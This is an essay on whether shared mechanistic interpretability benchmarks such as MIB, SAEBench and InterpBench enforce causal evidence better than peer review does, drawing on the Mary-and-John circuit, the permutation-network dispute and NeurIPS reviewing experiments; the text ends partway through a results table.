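# Shared interpretability benchmarks as de facto evidence standards

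## Claims about model internals and the tests they face

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, but no one designs the procedure those numbers implement. Researchers have to recover it afterwards by measuring what happens inside the network and changing parts of it to see what breaks. They publish claims about internals, such as that one component detects repeated words or that another copies a name. Much of this work appears in blog posts, preprints and company reports instead of journals. Over the past few years, researchers have also built shared benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks and scores that anyone can run. A few of these have become de facto standards, meaning that readers expect papers to report a score even though no organization requires one.

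### Mary, John and twenty-six attention heads

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Interpretability in the Wild* that 26 of the model's attention heads perform most of the computation for it.

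A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. An attention head is a small unit within a layer that moves information from earlier words to the current one; GPT-2 small has 144 of them. According to Wang and colleagues, one group of heads detects that "John" has occurred twice, and a second group uses that signal to make a third group attend less to "John". The third group, the Name Mover Heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

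To test this, they measured how well the model does the task. A model gives every candidate next word a score, called a logit, and the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shows how strongly it prefers the right name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average gap was 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

The easiest evidence to gather for the claim is correlation. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and that the more attention a head gives a name, the more strongly it pushes the output towards that name (a correlation above 0.81). This is suggestive, but a component can track something without influencing the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, makes this point about probes, which are small classifiers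 trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means deleting a component's contribution and observing the output. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their mean over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. They did not set the activations to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Using the mean erases which name the component was carrying but preserves the fact that it was carrying a name.

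When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. The small change therefore doesn't refute the claim that the Name Mover Heads normally do this copying. More generally, a component may be in use even if ablating it does no damage. When ablation does cause damage, it still doesn't show which part of the deleted information mattered.

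The more precise test is an intervention that replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on another input, to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers call this activation patching or interchange intervention. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second, similar prompt, overwrites the activation of interest with the saved one, and records how the output changes. If the experimenter chooses prompts that differ in only one respect, the swap isolates the effect of that difference.

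Wang and colleagues used a swap of this kind to test whether the heads that detect the repeated name pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. When they swapped in activations from sentences where the position differed, the gap between the names fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the next group of heads directly. When they used activations from sentences where the repeated name differed but stood in the same place, the gap fell by less than 8% as much as it did with direct patching. So these heads pass on mostly position. Deleting the heads could not have shown this, since deletion removes both kinds of information together.

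Swapping activations between runs has its own limitations. Putting corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads do the same job in parallel, corrupting one of them changes nothing, although restoring either would bring the behaviour back. A swap also can't detect anything that the two prompts share. If every prompt calls for a name, the experiment will miss whatever makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word.

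No single experiment is enough to support a claim about a model's internals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence as a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. Causal evidence means evidence of this type, as opposed to correlation.

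### Circuits, sparse autoencoders and featurizers

The 26 heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The usual measure of a circuit's quality is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated or swapped. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for theirs.

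They also acknowledged that that figure proves little. A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and some others scored about as well. To tell the two circuits apart, Wang and colleagues had to remove further heads, at random or by group, from both the circuit and the full model, then check whether circuit and model still behaved alike. Their own circuit passed those checks. They then searched for the most damaging removals and found sets of heads whose loss made circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, on a scale where the whole effect is 3.56. On that test their circuit did no better than the cruder one.

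The 87% also depends on how faithfulness is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six decisions that measuring faithfulness requires, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and what value to put in their place. They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same choices. When they tried different choices on the circuit of Wang and colleagues, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero, which would mean that the circuit makes "John" the more likely answer. Results also varied widely between sentences, and the circuit and the model disagreed on many of them even when the average was good.

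None of this makes the original claim false. Miller and colleagues argue that the method of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation tests which components choose the right name, given that a name is due, while zero ablation also tests which components determine that a name is due. Both are reasonable things to test. But without an account of how it was measured, a faithfulness score is close to meaningless and can't be compared with a score from another paper.

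Attention heads are also a rather coarse unit. Heads and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. To separate these concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that rewrites an activation vector (the list of numbers at one point in the network) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, such as French text or the name of a city. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the original vector accurately and penalises it for using many latents at once. This objective doesn't measure whether latents match concepts, so researchers have to test that afterwards.

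An SAE is a featurizer, meaning any map from an activation vector to new coordinates in which researchers look for concepts. A plain rotation of the vector is also a featurizer. The heads that steer the Name Movers output a mix of two signals, one about the repeated name and one about its position. A good featurizer would put these signals in separate coordinates, so that an experimenter could swap one without changing the other.

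### Claims about a model and claims about a method

"These 26 heads complete the sentence" is a claim about one model, and the experiments above test it directly. They took a group of researchers a lot of manual work, so an obvious next step was to automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, presents ACDC, a method that starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the value of one connection at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt, and keeps the connection if replacing it changes the result.

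The claim about ACDC is of a different sort, that the procedure finds the right connections both on this model and on others. A single success or failure can't settle it. Testing it requires many cases, rival procedures run on the same cases, and some way of telling right answers from wrong ones. Benchmarks mostly test claims of this second sort. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say explicitly in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) that their circuit scores compare discovery methods, not individual circuits.

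A method that ranks first on average can still return a wrong circuit for the model being studied, so anyone who wants to rely on that circuit still has to test it with interventions. A good ranking is a reason to start with that method.

### The complaint that came first

The case for benchmarks predates the benchmarks researchers now use. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained that people in the field judged interpretations by intuition, finding an explanation that fitted a result and presenting that hypothesis as a conclusion. When researchers did measure something, he argued, they tended to use a different measure in each paper, and could pick one that made their technique look good.

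Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, repeated the charge two years later, saying it was common to confuse hypotheses with conclusions. They gave examples of why intuition fails, including a study of BERT, an older language model. People in the study looked at the texts that most strongly activated a direction inside the network and wrote down what the direction seemed to mean. When the texts came from a different dataset, they gave the same direction dramatically different meanings.

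Casper proposed a remedy from engineering, arguing that an interpretation is credible when someone can do something useful with it and that the field should agree on shared tasks that measure this. To build one such test, he and his coauthors planted hidden triggers in image classifiers and used a multiple-choice quiz to check whether nine visualisation methods helped people identify them. Even with the better methods, people chose the right answer less than half the time. The result is discouraging, but a field can learn this kind of thing only from a test that methods can fail.

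Wang and colleagues had tried something similar. Their circuit depends on detecting the duplicated name, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a control where only the subject's name was repeated. This is good work as a prediction from a hypothesis but weaker as engineering, and they conceded that someone could have found the same trick without knowing about the circuit.

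### Three kinds of benchmark

Everything depends on what counts as the right answer, and benchmark builders have settled on three ways of supplying one.

One way to test claims about a model's internals is to use a network whose correct answer is known because researchers built it in. They can compile a simple program directly into the network's weights, or constrain training so that the network implements a chosen algorithm, as was done for the networks in InterpBench. This ground truth is nearly airtight, but which connections count as correct can still depend on how they are tested. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled network that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore looks dispensable when its activations are swapped for those from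 another input, because nothing changes, but the network fails when they are set to zero. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three discovery methods that relied on swaps scored lower for omitting it. When Miller and colleagues also used swaps to define the true circuit, and tested the methods on single connections, all three scored perfectly.

No one has ground truth for the internals of an ordinary language model, so the second kind of benchmark uses proxy metrics, which are measurable stand-ins for a quality that can't be measured directly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight such metrics, including how well a single latent picks out a known concept and how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. They used several metrics because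 they didn't trust any single one, and they found that gains on commonly used metrics did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

The third approach is standardised intervention, and MIB is the main example. Mueller and colleagues use ordinary models and standardise the tasks, the pairs of prompts for each swap and the scoring formula, all of which Miller and colleagues had found varied between papers. One of the four tasks is the sentence about Mary and John, with 40,000 variants and a private test set of names and objects. MIB also includes one network with a built-in circuit, so the approaches can be combined. The sentence has lasted well as a testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the same task, partly because a single word decides success and partly because there were earlier circuits to compare against.

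Each of these designs reflects a decision about what is worth measuring. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and theirs prioritizes locating mechanisms and confirming them causally. Someone who cares more about finding hidden flaws, as Casper does, would build a different test and might well get a different ranking.

Any choice of benchmark is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. A less extreme problem is probably more common. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) observes that new SAE designs are justified by small differences in SAEBench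 scores and that later work builds on whichever variant won. If the scores are noisy, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and miss real ones.

Do the benchmarks that the field now relies on enforce rigor better than reviewers do? Can a good score substitute for the causal evidence it was meant to require?

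## What peer review caught and missed in a dispute over small networks

A dispute over very small networks shows unusually clearly how well peer reviewers enforce rigor, which helps in judging whether benchmarks do it better. Two groups of researchers trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached incompatible conclusions about how it works. Both papers passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues in AI, a year apart. A third group then worked out what each had got right.

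The task is to combine permutations. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, like a shuffle of five cards, and there are 120 of them. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle, which mathematicians call the product of the two. The network receives two permutations and must output their product, so it has only 14,400 possible inputs, and researchers can run every one. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step called ReLU. With so few inputs and such simple neurons, this network should be one of the easiest to explain with certainty.

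### Two explanations of one network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network using representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their product. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It then tests each of the 120 candidate answers by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes that candidate. For the right candidate, this gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing and has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal). For example, with the 5-by-5 matrices that reorder five items, the trace is the number of items that stay in place, so it reaches five only for the permutation that moves nothing.

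Reviewers had four lines of evidence to judge. Two patterns that the theory predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The tables that encode the inputs used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, the number that the two relevant representations need. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the matrix for the product from the hidden layer almost without error. When they deleted the part of the hidden activations that carries the main product matrix, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing.

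This is good evidence by the standards of the field, and it includes an intervention. But it doesn't explain how a layer that can only add and clip could multiply 4-by-4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues spelled out the multiplication only for the simplest representation, where each matrix is a single number.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication outside that simplest case. They noticed that almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products stay in the set, and it divides all the permutations into equal-sized blocks called cosets. One block contains every permutation that sends item 1 to place 5. In their example of a neuron that tracks this block, the first input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, the second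 contributes one of the same five values, and the two cancel exactly when the product is in the block. So if the neuron fires, the product can't be in the block. Together, enough of these neurons rule out every answer but the right one.

Across 128 networks trained on five items and 100 trained on six, more than 99.2% of neurons showed this pattern to some degree. Deleting the neurons that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still reached 99% and 98% accuracy. Stander and colleagues also addressed the earlier evidence by proving that if the network counts how many blocks a candidate shares with the right answer, its output scores will correlate with the traces that the matrix account predicts.

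Both teams had therefore found real regularities. Each deleted what it considered noise under its own theory, and the network still worked. But the neurons turned out to have both properties, so each explanation would probably have passed the other team's deletion test too.

### A network that has no cosets to use

Stander and colleagues knew that observation wasn't enough, so they designed interventions to break the circuit in targeted ways. They swapped the tables that encode the two inputs, flipped the sign of one input's contribution or of both, added noise, and replaced the clipping step with the absolute value. Every result matched their predictions. They singled out the drop in the network's loss under the absolute-value change as a strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

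In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53). Because 53 is prime, the group has only trivial subgroups, so a network that learns this operation can't be using cosets. The accuracies after each change were as follows.

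| Change to the network | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two encoding tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value in place of clipping | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

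Every change affects both kinds of network in the same direction. The strange drop in loss also appears, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Clipping a number x at zero gives half of x plus half of its absolute value. In the permutation networks, the half-x terms sum to zero across neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the remaining signal. This lowers the loss by making a network that already gets nearly everything right more confident in its answers.

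This matters because benchmarks are supposed to uphold a standard of causal evidence. Stander and colleagues did intervene, and a bad result would have refuted their explanation. But an intervention supports an explanation only against rivals that predict a different outcome, and their test included no such rival. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions here could give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

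A reviewer can ask of any paper whether the result would have come out differently if the claim were wrong. A benchmark score is no substitute for this question, because whoever designs the benchmark fixes the comparison before seeing the claim. Whether or not any reviewer asked it in this case, the claim was published. The published account also never mentions the bias, a constant that the network adds to each output score, though Wu and colleagues found it to be large. The paper even states that the number of swaps needed to build a given permutation is fixed, when only whether that number is odd or even is fixed. This error doesn't affect the argument, but it concerns material taught in a first course on group theory.

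### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. For permutations of five items, the main representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, which act on points in four-dimensional space. Each of the 120 matrices shuffles the same five points among themselves, and these points are evenly spaced on a sphere. With four items, the equivalent points are the corners of a tetrahedron, which is easier to picture. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set, after rho, the usual symbol for a representation, and they found these sets in the trained weights.

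In their account, the network assigns a neuron (or several that act as one) to each ordered pair of points. Together these neurons give a candidate answer z, for inputs x and y, the score

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where b and b′ run over all pairs of points and a is a fixed direction. The matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. If the candidate is right, this matrix changes nothing, and the largest penalties would come from pairs in which b and b′ are the same point. For those pairs b − b′ is zero, so the penalty vanishes. If the candidate is wrong, the matrix can move one point onto a different one, and a full-sized penalty counts. The right answer wins because it avoids the worst penalties. At no stage does the network have to multiply two matrices together.

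Both earlier findings follow from this. A neuron's values come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because many permutations leave a given point fixed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set, so each earlier team had found half of the description. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but couldn't explain. The smallest ρ-set for the common one has 5 points and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 points and needs 100.

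A neat explanation that incorporates two earlier ones could still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about each network. Their program takes a trained network and an explanation of it, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the runner-up in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the effect those differences could have on it, the real network must be right. The program returns the share of inputs for which this holds. A false explanation can make that guarantee too low but never too high.

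Running all 14,400 inputs, the obvious baseline, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. On 100 networks this took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest, and it reached at least 95% for 45 of the 100. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where the guarantee failed and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

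A program built on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues say this is less damning than it looks. The coset account leaves a lot unspecified, and the program has to assume the worst case for those parts. Someone also has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a clumsy translation will produce a poor bound from a decent idea. So a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, while a low one mostly shows that the explanation is incomplete or badly translated.

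A good reviewer might have noticed the unexplained multiplication step in the first paper or asked for a control network in the second, but reviewers could not have settled the dispute. The third paper did so with new mathematics, a hundred new networks and a new kind of test. Twenty months passed between the first preprint and the third. Even then, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. Their method is a second and a half faster than brute force, but on a problem small enough for brute force and far smaller than a language model.

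### The same paper in front of two committees

One dispute can't show how well peer review works in general. NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this twice by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found disagreement on 203, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Both committees rejected most of the papers, so the disagreement rate was higher among accepted papers.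 In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with rigor. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores was opinion particular to one reviewer. That seems natural when reviewers have to rate novelty and importance along with correctness.

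Some of the disagreement does concern rigor. In another group of split decisions, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work. The chairs rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them. That is 1% of the experiment's 401 acceptances, and it must be an underestimate of the flawed papers that got through, because flaws that both committees missed don't appear in the data. As far as outsiders can tell, the permutation papers had flaws of this kind. Nothing in them was fraudulent or careless enough to stop publication, and it took specialists to find what was wrong.

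Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 submissions and concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relationship with later citations, but among rejected papers, lower scores did go with fewer citations. Citations are a rough measure of influence and an even rougher one of truth, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers catch errors.

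Submissions grew from 1,678 to 9,122 between the two experiments, and the 2021 conference used more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers, but disagreement stayed about the same. At least up to 2021, the workload hadn't caused the collapse that people often complain about. Both experiments came before reviewers could easily have a language model write a plausible review, so neither measures how that has affected reviewing since.

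Giving everyone the same verdict does not in itself make a benchmark better, despite what these figures might suggest. Writing about committees, Cortes and Lawrence point out that two of them could agree perfectly and still choose badly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. They add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be preferable because it stops one kind of paper from losing out every time. A benchmark with a mistake in it applies the same mistake to every method submitted.

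### Work that reviewers never see

Peer review covers only submitted papers. Interpretability researchers also publish in forum posts, research threads on company websites, and system cards, the documents that AI companies release with a new model to describe how they tested it. Conference committees don't review these, but anyone can run a benchmark on a method from a blog post.

Some of this work is important. Causal scrubbing, which Wu and colleagues list among the main techniques for evaluating explanations, came out as a post on the Alignment Forum in 2022. Casper complained about the field's standards in a series of posts on the same site. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their list of practical uses of interpretability. They say that leading experts check their own studies rigorously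 before release and that the wider community has no such assurance. Even where the internal checks are rigorous, outsiders have to take them on trust.

Criticism of published work is just as scattered. Lan and colleagues describe replications, failed attempts and objections spread over Discord servers, Twitter threads, forum comments and private messages, where newcomers won't find them and they may disappear. Some of the exchange in the permutation dispute was informal too. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. This was a good way to handle a disagreement, but the paper doesn't include the discussions.

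Lan and colleagues open with the permutation dispute and propose a public platform for continuous reviewing to complement peer review. Researchers could post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, link them to the relevant claims, and comment or revise at any time. Advice that repeatedly proved useful would become guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn people who follow the claim if one of those assumptions proved false.

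Lan and colleagues describe the dispute slightly inaccurately, in a way that affects their proposal. They say the first two papers couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent, but Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier setup precisely. Much of the evidence fitted both explanations, and common methods wouldn't have changed that. Lan and colleagues suggest backing claims with ablations or other interventions, which both papers did. They also suggest running the method on a null baseline, such as a random network, and confirming that the result gets worse. This might have led a reviewer to ask for something like the addition network, which would have served the guideline's purpose, but a reviewer who read it literally might have settled for random weights.

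They see this danger too. They warn of a "false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist" and want any standard to be one consideration among many. Some critics fear that standards will stifle a young field, and their answer is that guidelines should cover only minimal requirements and that the community should drop any it can't justify. This is sensible, but guidelines this limited can't decide hard cases alone, so someone still has to read the paper and think about what its experiments show.

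The larger problem is finding people to do that. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and they hope public profiles will let researchers build a reputation for it, as programmers do on sites such as Stack Overflow. They have not yet gathered the users the platform would need. In the permutation dispute, people twice checked earlier results in depth, but each time they got a new theory and a paper of their own, which most replications don't offer.

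## InterpBench: networks trained to contain a known circuit

Anyone who proposes a method for checking circuits should show that it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. This is hard to do with ordinary networks because nobody has a list of their true circuits. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead built small networks whose circuits they had chosen in advance.

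Before that, researchers mostly graded automated methods against circuits that people had found by hand, such as the one for Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues tested how well that circuit works as a grading standard. They swapped the activations of one component of GPT-2 small at a time, over 10,000 sentences, and counted how often the output changed. Swapping a component in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for one outside it, though some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. Those averages leave out the first layer's MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each word separately. Swapping that block changed the output 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues hadn't studied it, so it isn't in their circuit and a method that correctly reported it would get a lower score.

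### Compiling a program into a network

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write its weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. An operation that changes each item in a sequence separately becomes an MLP block, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which values each variable can take and places each block in a layer after the blocks it depends on. It then gives every variable its own directions in the activation vector and writes out the weights.

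This compiler produced the network that Miller and colleagues examined, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The network's activation vector has 14 numbers at each position, and 12 of them encode the input. An MLP block sets one of the other two to 1 wherever the character is an x. An attention head then averages that number over the positions so far and writes the result into the remaining one.

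Tracr networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. It also has no superposition, the sharing of directions between concepts that researchers think is common in trained networks. A discovery method could do well on Tracr networks by exploiting this sparsity and then fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this and advised treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

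Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use a shorter activation vector. The network that counts the letter x still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' activations and the originals was only about 0.8, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The compiled version had a separate slot for each position that a number might move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described exactly how the network sorted, even though the training had changed only the weights that did the compressing.

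### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues used the compiled network as a specification and trained a new network from scratch to carry out the same steps in chosen parts of the network. They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). This method trains a network to respond to interventions as a given causal structure predicts, on the premise that a network that responds this way has that structure.

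The researcher first assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network. In InterpBench, each attention head in the compiled network gets a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP block gets the MLP block in its layer. Each round of training then takes two inputs, a base b and a source s, and picks one step V. The compiled network H runs on b, with V set to the value it would have on s. The new network L also runs on b, with the same swap in Π(V), the components assigned to V. The training penalises any difference between the two outputs:

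Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here IntInv is the output after the swap, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. When this term reaches zero, every swap in an assigned component has the effect the program predicts.

This procedure never swaps the values of components that have no assigned step. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three units, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network can give the right answer for every x and pass every swap test while the other two units still influence the output. Suppose the assigned unit computes 3x + 2, and the other two add x and −x, which cancel. Swapping the assigned unit's value gives the predicted result. But if x is 1 and the second unit's value is replaced with the one it takes when x is 4, the output changes from 5 to 8. A discovery method that reported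 all three units would be right about the network but would be scored as wrong, because the answer key lists only the assigned unit.

The stricter version, which Gupta and colleagues call Strict Interchange Intervention Training, adds a second term:

Σ Loss( y, IntInv(L, b, s, U) )

U is a component with no assigned step, and y is the correct answer for the base input. Training now penalizes the network whenever a swap in U changes its answer. A third term rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

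Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until two measures reached 100% on validation data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps in assigned components after which the network gives the output the program predicts. The second, strict IIA, is the share of swaps in spare components that leave the output unchanged. When they trained networks without the strictness term, several components outside the circuit had large effects, so the term seems necessary.

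Training initially swapped only one spare component at a time, so two spare components could in principle back each other up, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small. When Gupta and colleagues expanded the benchmark, they swapped a random half of the spare components together, which discourages such backups. The 16 networks used in their published comparison were trained with the older procedure.

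### Eighty-six small networks

InterpBench now contains 86 networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 came from TracrBench, a collection that language models also helped write. The programs perform tasks such as removing repeated items, flagging messages that contain spam words, or checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. The remaining network performs a simplified version of the Mary and John task in three steps, each assigned to a whole layer.

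To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, trained on the same tasks in the usual way. For the task of counting the letter x, they measured the KL divergence between the networks' weight distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence from the natural network was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran the discovery method ACDC at a range of settings, replaced the components it rejected with their average activations, and recorded each network's accuracy. Over five tasks, these accuracies correlated at 0.80 between strictly trained and natural networks, and at 0.57 between compiled and natural ones.

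This shows that the networks are more realistic than Tracr's, but not that they are very realistic. Two networks can have weights that are similar overall but arranged quite differently, and the second check relies on one of the methods the benchmark is meant to grade. The natural networks are also tiny and perform one task each, so a network can resemble them without being much like a language model. Networks trained without the strictness term came slightly closer to the natural ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86). This would fit with the strictness term making networks somewhat less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim.

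### Five methods compared, and compared again

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC tests connections one at a time. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps or drops each component, with a reward for dropping as many as possible. An edgewise version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every swap at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages several such estimates to get a more accurate one.

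InterpBench scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than node-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Testing against known circuits had apparently settled a question left open by Conmy and colleagues, who invented ACDC. They had found the two methods about equally good on a handful of tasks, using mostly hand-found circuits as the answer key.

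The other comparisons are less clear. ACDC also beat edgewise subnetwork probing (p = 0.028), but the difference was too little to count as "small" on the scale Gupta and colleagues use. With ten pairs of methods to compare, that p-value isn't much evidence. They found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG and concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to establish that two methods are equal.

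InterpBench also reports that the gradients in its networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to 100% on both accuracy measures. Subnetwork probing and EAP both depend on gradients, so their low scores might come from how the networks were made. ACDC may also have benefited from the training method, because it searches by swapping activations, the same operation that defined the circuits during training.

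A rerun two years later makes these worries more serious. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) retested all five methods, along with two of their own, on 15 InterpBench networks and one they trained themselves. The table compares their results with the original ones. Its second column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score for the rival method, counting ties as half.

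| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher (Gupta and colleagues) | p-value | Median AUROC in the rerun (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | – | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.975 |
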